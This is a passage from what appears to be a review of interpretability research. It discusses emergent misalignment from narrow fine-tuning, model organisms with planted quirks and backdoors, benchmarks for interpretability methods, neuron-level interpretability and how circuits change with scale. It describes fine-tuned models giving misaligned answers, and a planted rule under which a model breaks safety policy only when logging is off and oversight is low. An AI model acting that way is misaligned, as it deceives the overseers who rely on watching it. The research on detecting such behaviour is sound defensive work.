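
so this wasn't luck. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

The evidence comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The three copies also started from the same model and were trained in nearly the same way, and all three datasets consist of requests for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this last similarity matters, because misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content.

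The format also changed what happened inside the model. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each trained model and compared the directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. A researcher who compared only the advice datasets could reasonably have concluded that there is a general misalignment direction.

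Other incidental features of training can mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also tracked a sudden change in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to misalignment. That change appeared the first time they trained the model on harmful advice but not the second.

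*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the effect of adapter rank on broad misalignment depends on model size. In Qwen2.5-32B, broad misalignment was most common with a rank-1 adapter and fell close to zero as the rank rose to 64. In the 7B and 14B versions, it stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A small model given the same training may therefore not acquire the behaviour.

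The reported rates are hard to compare, because researchers usually have another model judge the answers. Haseeb and Tahir counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, while Rao and colleagues required more than 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate for the same answers changed substantially when the judge or the threshold changed.

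### How the training method affects what researchers find

A behaviour that researchers have trained into a model may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 model organisms built from two models of about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

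They trained each quirk in seven ways. Six used example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh built the quirk into the original preference training that turns the base model into an assistant, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed it about equally often, so that one version wouldn't be easier to detect just because its quirk was stronger.

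They then applied four interpretability methods. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. Another steered the model with the difference between its internal values and those of the original model. The other two were the logit lens and a variant that corrects for differences between layers.

The results varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk or the starting model. The most consistent finding was that a quirk built into the original training was hard to detect. With the oracle and with steering, that version was almost always the hardest or second hardest to detect. Mixing in unrelated text, which many researchers had expected to hide a quirk, had no reliable effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made detection substantially harder twice, easier twice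 and no different four times.

Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. These were much harder to interpret, and the oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained organisms. The rate was only 5.6% when the model that supplied the outputs had learned its quirk from pairs of answers. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, whereas these models were trained on answers that were normal apart from the quirk.

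Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences, since shuffling the order of the training data had little effect. However, the team tried this only with the cake facts, which were hard to detect anyway. The study is also limited because the quirks are harmless, the models are small, and the more realistic training changed only one stage of the process. Still, it shows that two models can behave alike but differ greatly in how easily researchers can find out why.

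### When a trained-in behaviour is fair evidence

Developers deliberately train deployed assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a small model that a researcher trains to refuse has acquired the behaviour in broadly the same way. The comparison is weaker for evaluation awareness, which developers didn't set out to teach. A researcher who trains it in with a few thousand examples may create a simple mechanism that has no equivalent in a model where it developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned.

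Whether an organism is good enough also depends on the claim. Llama 1B's improvement after training is good evidence that a model of that size can learn to locate an altered sentence. It is weak evidence about how Llama 8B does this, to some extent, without special training. For a method meant to detect hidden behaviour, failure on an organism is usually more informative than success. If the method can't find a quirk planted by narrow fine-tuning, it will probably struggle with something subtler. Success may depend on having the original model for comparison, as the strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally did. When a behaviour arises without being planted, there may be no earlier version of the model that differs only in lacking it.

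A claim about the mechanism needs more support. The researcher should train the behaviour into the model using at least two methods and two data formats, and check that the resulting versions show it about equally often. They also need a control model trained on harmless data of the same format and length, because some internal changes will come from the fine-tuning itself. If the same heads or directions appear in every version but not in the control, they are less likely to be a product of one training recipe.

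The most direct test of a finding from a model organism is to use it to predict what will happen in a model that developed the behaviour without training aimed at it. For example, researchers who found a direction in the organism might predict that removing it from the other model will make the behaviour rarer. This test is worth doing even when the behaviour looks the same in both models, because in Li and colleagues' experiment, removing a direction taken from one misaligned model made another misaligned model worse.

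## Testing interpretability methods on small models

To find out whether an interpretability method works, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and nearly all of those cases are small models. If a circuit-finding program returns 20 attention heads for some behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, there is no known correct list to check them against. Faithfulness scores are only a partial substitute, because a circuit with obvious gaps can still score well, as the 13-head circuit for name-picking did.

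### Building the mechanism in

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one component marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then averages the marks by attending equally to all the tokens so far. The compiler sets the weights without any training, so the researcher knows what every component does.

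Passing a test on a compiled network shows little more than that a method's logic is sound. A compiled network keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and most of its weights are zero. Trained networks are much less tidy, so a method that depends on tidiness could pass the test and still fail on GPT-2. Failing the test is usually a bad sign, but a sparse autoencoder might fail because it is meant to separate overlapping features, and a compiled network may have none.

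The networks in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) are more realistic. They learn by gradient descent, so their weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but the training forces them to use a chosen circuit. It copies internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and rewards the network if the output changes as the intended program predicts. It also penalises any component outside the circuit that affects the output. This penalty discourages backup heads like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, so a method can do well on *InterpBench* even if such heads would cause it to give wrong results.

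### The greater-than circuit

Researchers can avoid artificial training by using a circuit already mapped by hand in an ordinary model. The name-picking circuit is the usual choice. Another comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 11. They found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

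Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the greater-than task to test cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic researchers had introduced for tracing circuits. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the features describe what the MLP computes. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of all later MLPs. Greater-than is a good test because its known circuit relies heavily on MLPs.

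Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text. The transcoders had 49,152 features per layer (64 for each of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream) and 589,824 in total. The best version had a token accuracy of only 59%, so it was an imperfect copy of the MLPs.

The researchers then traced how features influenced the output on the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens, they kept the 16 most influential features, or up to 160 in all. To see what these features did, they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. For a feature in layer ℓ, the effect on token t is

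effect(t) = a × (d_ℓ + … + d_12) · u_t

where a is how active the feature is, d_i is the vector it contributes at layer i, and u_t is the vector for t in the model's token table.

Many of the features were clearly relevant. The feature that most influenced the answer "18" is in layer 8, and in ordinary text it fires on later years in passages full of dates. On the test prompts, it raised the scores of years above 12, especially those above 60. But unlike the neurons in the known circuit, it barely adjusted to the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790.

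Other features were very narrow. One responded only to starting years from 6 to 14, and another only to 11. A fairly influential feature worked against the task by promoting small numbers after small starting years. Another feature, which had no clear counterpart in the known circuit, promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it fired on words such as the "and" in "pros and cons".

Finding relevant features with transcoders took much less work than the original study, but the results didn't reproduce the mechanism that study described. Part of the mismatch probably comes from choosing the features on a single prompt. Features that matter after 11 will include some that respond only to 11 and some that promote everything above 12. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, and Goodfire suggests that doing the same might give a cleaner circuit.

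The known circuit may also be incomplete, and the odd-even feature may in fact help GPT-2 small choose a year. Goodfire's analysis can't settle this, because it measured each feature's direct effect on the scores without switching the feature off. A simple next test would be to switch off the odd-even feature and check whether even years become less likely. Goodfire also selected the clearest and most interesting features by hand, so the results don't show what share of the known mechanism the transcoders recovered.

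### Planting a rule by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers plant a rule in a model that already handles ordinary language. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Each copy learned to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. A randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields determined the right answer. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only if logging is off, oversight is low and the estimated risk is above 70.

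Finding a model's rule by examining its internals doesn't show that the examination was necessary if the model would have explained the rule when asked. This problem affects many tests of interpretability methods, so Zhong and colleagues trained some copies to explain their rule correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a false rule based on other fields.

For each copy, GPT-5.1 received ten descriptions with the model's answers and the output of one interpretability method, and proposed a rule to explain the answers. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 descriptions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 predicted the model's answer.

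| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

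Asking the model worked best when its answers were true. When they were not, only gradients and relevance patching clearly helped. Gradients measure how much a small change to each field would shift the model's preference between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The other methods did about as well as having no extra information, or slightly worse.

Even the gains from relevance patching were modest. A simple program that took a majority vote among the decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. It had the advantage of starting from the fact that the rule was a decision tree, but it used no information from inside the model. With four-field rules and no explanation, every method scored between about 57% and 61%, and a program that copied the answer from the most similar example scored 59.0%.

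The methods did better at identifying which fields mattered. On a score that rewards finding the right fields and penalizes including wrong ones, relevance patching reached 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. The final accuracy did not reflect much of what it found, because GPT-5.1 also had to work out the exact thresholds.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each method's raw output distinguished the fields in the rule from the others. The two gradient-based methods did this fairly well, scoring above 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.5, so misreading by GPT-5.1 can't explain their failure. The logit lens output mostly reflected which field was being examined, whether or not the model used that field to decide.

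Google trained the sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 before anyone planted a rule, so they may have struggled because they had no features for the new computation. Autoencoders trained on the altered models might do better. But an auditor of a fine-tuned model would often have the same problem, and Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to cope with realistic audits.

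Small testbeds also make it cheap to search for better methods automatically. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25.5 hours and $600 on 78 attempts to beat the existing methods. On the car-buying models, it reached 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error. The agent tried sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and other signals, but found no better starting point than gradients.

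### Comparing methods across models with MIB

Tests with known answers often cover one model and one kind of task. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also includes an InterpBench model, whose circuit is known.

One half of the benchmark tests methods that look for circuits. Researchers have to choose how many connections to include in a circuit, and a method can look good at one size and poor at another. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at many sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model's connections, the average distance from the full model is

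∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A score of 0 would mean that the circuit matched the model at every size. The other half tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Researchers check this by copying the supposed representation from one prompt to another and seeing whether the model's answer changes as expected.

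GPT-2 small can be tested only on the name-picking task, because it fails at arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 0.5B can also answer the simple multiple-choice questions, but the harder science questions require a larger model. Name-picking is therefore the only task on which all four models can be compared directly. If a method does well on name-picking in GPT-2 and badly on arithmetic in Llama, the difference could be due to the model or the task.

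Overall, the most successful circuit-finding methods either used gradients to estimate each connection's effect or trained a mask to select which connections to keep. For locating quantities inside the model, the best method learned the relevant directions from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw internal values.

The method with the best average may not be the best on a new model. In the planted-quirk experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the ranking of methods often changed even between two starting models of similar size. Gradients are a more encouraging case because they did well in both MIB and Pando, which set quite different tasks. But a researcher choosing a method for Llama should give more weight to results on Llama than to results on GPT-2 small.

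### Good scores on a network that has learned nothing

A test should also include a case where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised networks.

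To score the features, a large Llama model wrote an explanation of what each one responded to. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. By several measures, the autoencoders also rebuilt the internal values of both kinds of network with similar accuracy.

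A network with random weights turns the same token into the same starting vector each time, and some trace of that vector survives through the layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on the word "bank", and a language model can easily explain it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the explanation scores fell to near chance.

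The features did differ in how varied their triggers were. If p_t is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, the spread is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires only on " bank" has a spread of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, as expected if features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the random networks, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

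The result also depended on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, the explanation scores for random networks were relatively low, but the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores clearly separated the two. Anyone who had checked the score only on a tiny model would have concluded that it could reliably tell them apart. Researchers should therefore repeat the random-network control on each model they study and report both scores, since a high score for the trained network means little if the random one scores nearly as high.

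### The unreadable neurons of GPT-2 XL

A model may have readable structure that a method fails to find. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) tried to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation based on texts on which the neuron fired. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity.

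Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. About 1,000, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. These poor results strengthened the view that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. That view was a major reason for using sparse autoencoders. But OpenAI also reported that humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and that more capable models wrote better explanations than less capable ones, so some of the failure was due to the model writing the explanations.

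Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at Goodfire, returned to the question in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, the share was even higher.

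| Model | What was counted | Explainer | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 | A short explanation predicts over half the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | Cammarata, with modern AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | Cammarata, with modern AI tools | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

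The jump from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both, because GPT-2 XL hasn't changed and the sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description of it predicts its activity badly, for example because the neuron also fires weakly on many other things.

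These effects should be fairly easy to separate, because OpenAI released its explanations and scores for every neuron. Researchers could have a current model write new explanations for the same 500 neurons and score them by the 2023 method, so that any improvement would be due to the tools. They could also apply Cammarata's criterion to the old explanations to see how much difference it makes.

The increase from 70% to 90% could partly reflect a real difference between the models, but the unit of counting also changed. A neuron in Qwen3 can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counted these two poles separately. GPT-2's neurons can barely go negative, so only their positive pole matters. If 90% of Qwen3's poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of its neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a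 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

Cammarata mainly argues that many apparently unrelated triggers have something in common. A well-known neuron in an image model fires on cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, which supports this reading. He also describes a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

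The last example could count as one meaning or several, depending on the criterion. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Nanda also objected, Hindustan Times reports, that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron with a harmless main meaning could contribute to something dangerous in combination with other neurons.

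Testing whether a description predicts what a neuron does makes the argument less dependent on judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from a passage that made the neuron fire. This is an easy comparison, because most random text will have nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

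A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

These results mostly concern strong activity. Tigges and colleagues justify this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activity matters little on average, but it doesn't resolve Nanda's concern about completeness, because a rare but important behaviour might barely affect the average loss. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

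In a separate measurement published by Anthropic in November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by what makes it fire, even though it has a single, simple effect on the output.

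The 1% figure therefore can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, although both suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests the same, because it found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons were useful on problems with known answers. They compared the neurons of models with planted backdoors and other trained-in behaviours with those of the original models, and the comparison helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model, but usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

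### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Sometimes researchers can find out why a method is inaccurate by changing the model. One suspect is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it and again before the final token scores. Because components only add to the residual stream, it should be possible to divide a token's score among them. But with the rescaling, and leaving out some details, the score is

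u_t · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) / s

where c₁ to c_n are the components' contributions and s depends on their sum. Removing one component changes s, which changes the effect of all the others. Direct logit attribution, a method that divides the score in this way, usually treats s as fixed, so its answers are only approximate.

*Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2026) removed layer normalisation from every size of GPT-2 by fine-tuning. The models got only slightly worse. GPT-2 XL's loss rose by 0.03, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to correct next tokens fell by about 3%. In the altered models, direct logit attribution gives each component's direct effect exactly.

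Removing layer normalisation did not make attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation of activation patching, significantly more accurate. Many researchers might have expected an improvement, because layer normalisation is one of the operations that make gradients a poor guide to large changes. The result suggests that most of the error comes from other sources, which would have been hard to establish in the original models.

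The altered models are available to download, but researchers studying how GPT-2 regulates its confidence still need the original models. These contain "confidence neurons", which make a prediction more or less certain largely by changing the scale s. The neurons are inactive in the altered models.

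## Checking whether a finding holds in larger models

A study of one small model can't show whether its finding is specific to that model. To find out, researchers can repeat the study at several sizes. Before measuring, they need to choose models that differ mainly in size, confirm that each can do the task, and decide what would count as the same mechanism.

### Setting up the comparison

The models should come from one family. Pythia is the usual choice because all its sizes were trained on the same text, and its developers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. A LessWrong post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, shows the problem with comparing models from different families. It compares GPT-2 small with Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times as large. Texts on the same topic activated similar features at every layer examined in GPT-2, but only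 at the last one in Gemma. Size could explain this difference, but so could the models' designs, training data or sparse autoencoders.

The same post shows why each model has to be able to do the task. GPT-2 small got every maths problem wrong, so there were no successes to compare with its failures. Gemma got all the basic problems right, so it had no failures to use in the comparison until the author added harder problems.

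Even within a family, the parts of a model don't all grow in proportion. Pythia 1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia 410M but only a third as many attention heads. This affects any measure of circuit size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked in five Pythia models for circuits that copy a repeated sequence. It defined a circuit by its connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component.

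| Model | Attention heads | Possible connections | Share in the circuit | Approximate number in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the circuit's share of all connections falls from a third to less than 3%, but the number of connections in the circuit rises almost fivefold. A researcher could cite the share to argue that circuits get more concentrated as models grow, or the count to argue that they get bigger, so a study should report both. Neither figure is exact, because the threshold for dropping a connection differed between models.

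Deciding what counts as the same mechanism is harder. Head 6 in layer 4 of one model has no natural counterpart in another, so researchers have to compare the roles that heads play. Before looking at the larger model, they should write down a test for each role, how much of the effect the heads that pass must explain, and what result would count as failure. Without these criteria, it would be easy to find a head among Pythia 6.9B's 1,024 that looks like the expected one.

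### Name-picking from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used criteria of this kind. They followed four tasks through the training of the Pythia models: name-picking, greater-than, making verbs agree with their subjects, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They studied name-picking in the most detail. After working out the circuit in the finished Pythia 160M, they measured how far other models and earlier snapshots relied on each of its three steps:

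share = effect of ablating the heads with the expected role ÷ effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

The steps were detecting the repeated name, keeping the name mover heads from copying it, and writing the answer to the output. A head counted only if it passed a test for its role. For example, a name mover head had to copy names in more than 10% of cases.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares of the effect that came from heads with identified roles were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This is good evidence that the models use broadly the same algorithm. But when the share is 50%, half the effect comes from heads with no identified role, and what those heads do could change with model size.

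Some details did change with model size. The circuit in Pythia 160M had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models had them. Larger models also tended to use more components in their circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Pythia 70M never learned to pick names, so it couldn't be included in this comparison.

Individual heads were less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion, with no lasting loss in the model's performance. The heads a researcher finds can therefore depend on when training ended.

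The evidence comes from one model family, and the dataset for the name-picking task had only 70 prompts. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues have now found that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation, which supports the focus on roles in Tigges and colleagues' work.

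### Single neurons from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

A year earlier, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had compared what neurons represent in seven Pythia models. They trained probes for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, whether a word is a verb and what a named person does for a living. Each probe could use at most k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature closely. They scored the probes by

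F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it detects.

On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but this wasn't true of every feature. Facts about people tended to get a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while parts of speech and compound words looked similar at every size. Other features seemed to split, so where a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online.

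Feature splitting can mislead researchers who reuse a small model's probing data on a larger model. The best single neuron for "capitals" will score worse in the larger model because it detects only one kind of capital, and researchers may conclude that the feature has become less distinct. High precision with low recall suggests that the feature has split.

Ablating a single neuron can also have less effect in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues switched off one neuron that responds to French in each of two models, and the loss on French text rose by 8% in Pythia 70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 44 times as many neurons. The comparison covers only one neuron per model, but it suggests that researchers may need to ablate groups of neurons in a large model to see an effect that one neuron produces in a small one.

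Much of the research on features then moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, although Cammarata's work has recently revived interest in neurons.

### A circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the main early test at a much larger size. It studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, answers multiple-choice questions. When the models had to give the letter of the right answer, the versions with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters scored 25%, 26% and 68%. Guessing would score 25%. The 7B model scored 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seemed to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter.

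The standard methods worked on the 70B Chinchilla model. It has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, and the researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the correct letter's score. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another made the model mostly give the first question's answer.

Explaining what these components represent was harder. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right answer's letter and raise its score. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the information each head used to choose a letter into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item".

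They tested this by changing the labels. With random capital letters instead of A to D, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla also did badly on those questions. Position in the list therefore explains only part of what the heads do. The study did not examine how the model determines which answer is right.

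Mueller and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 0.5B show that simple multiple-choice questions no longer require such a large model. This supports Lieberum and colleagues' suspicion that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because their training text contained few such questions, not because the task was inherently hard. Researchers could now look for correct letter heads at several sizes of Qwen2.5, a comparison that wasn't possible in Chinchilla because only the largest model could do the task.

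### Moving features from a small model to a larger one

Instead of looking for the same feature twice, researchers can try to carry it from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, a NeurIPS paper, did this by learning a simple conversion between two residual streams:

h_large ≈ h_small P + b

P is a matrix and b is a vector. A second conversion goes from the large model to the small one, and training penalises both conversions if a round trip doesn't return roughly the original values. The model pairs were Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

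To test a conversion, they ran the early layers of one model and finished the computation in the other. On their own, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 2.77. Starting in small and finishing in medium gave 3.08, so medium's later layers could use nearly everything small's early layers had computed but couldn't recover what those layers had left out. The conversion worked less well in Gemma, where the same test gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone.

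Researchers can also apply the conversion to the weights of a sparse autoencoder. The converted autoencoder performed worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its features can occupy only as many dimensions as the small model has. But in Pythia 160M, training the converted autoencoder further reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. That estimate includes the computation used to learn the conversion, but not the computation used to run the models and collect their internal values. For small autoencoders, learning the conversion could take more computation than it saved.

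Across eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B reply in a particular language and used them in the 9B model. Some worked almost as well as vectors made for the larger model, while others hardly worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to work better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

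How well a feature transferred also depended on its kind. For GPT-2, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They classed features active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and those active in only some versions, such as one for animals, as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A semantic feature found in a small model therefore needs to be checked individually in the larger one.

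In all three pairs, the larger model was only about two to five times the size of the smaller one. The results don't show that a vector from GPT-2 small would work in a model thousands of times larger. Outside researchers also can't use the conversion on closed models, because learning it requires the larger model's internal values.

### Whether attention design matters more than size

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention heads affects how hard the model is to take apart more than its size does. Researchers often expect larger models to be harder because they spread each task over more components. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one to determine how much of each token's information, called its "value", to copy. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while groups of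 six or seven heads share them in Qwen2.5, which saves memory. Most frontier models use this shared design, called grouped-query attention, or something similar.

Venkatesh compared three sizes of each family on name-picking, induction and factual recall, and for each task ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of ablations needed and how many of 493 facts each model knew, based on its top three predictions. The shared facts are those that all three models in a family knew (84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5).

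| Model | Facts known | Name-picking | Induction | Recall, all known facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 91 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 265 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
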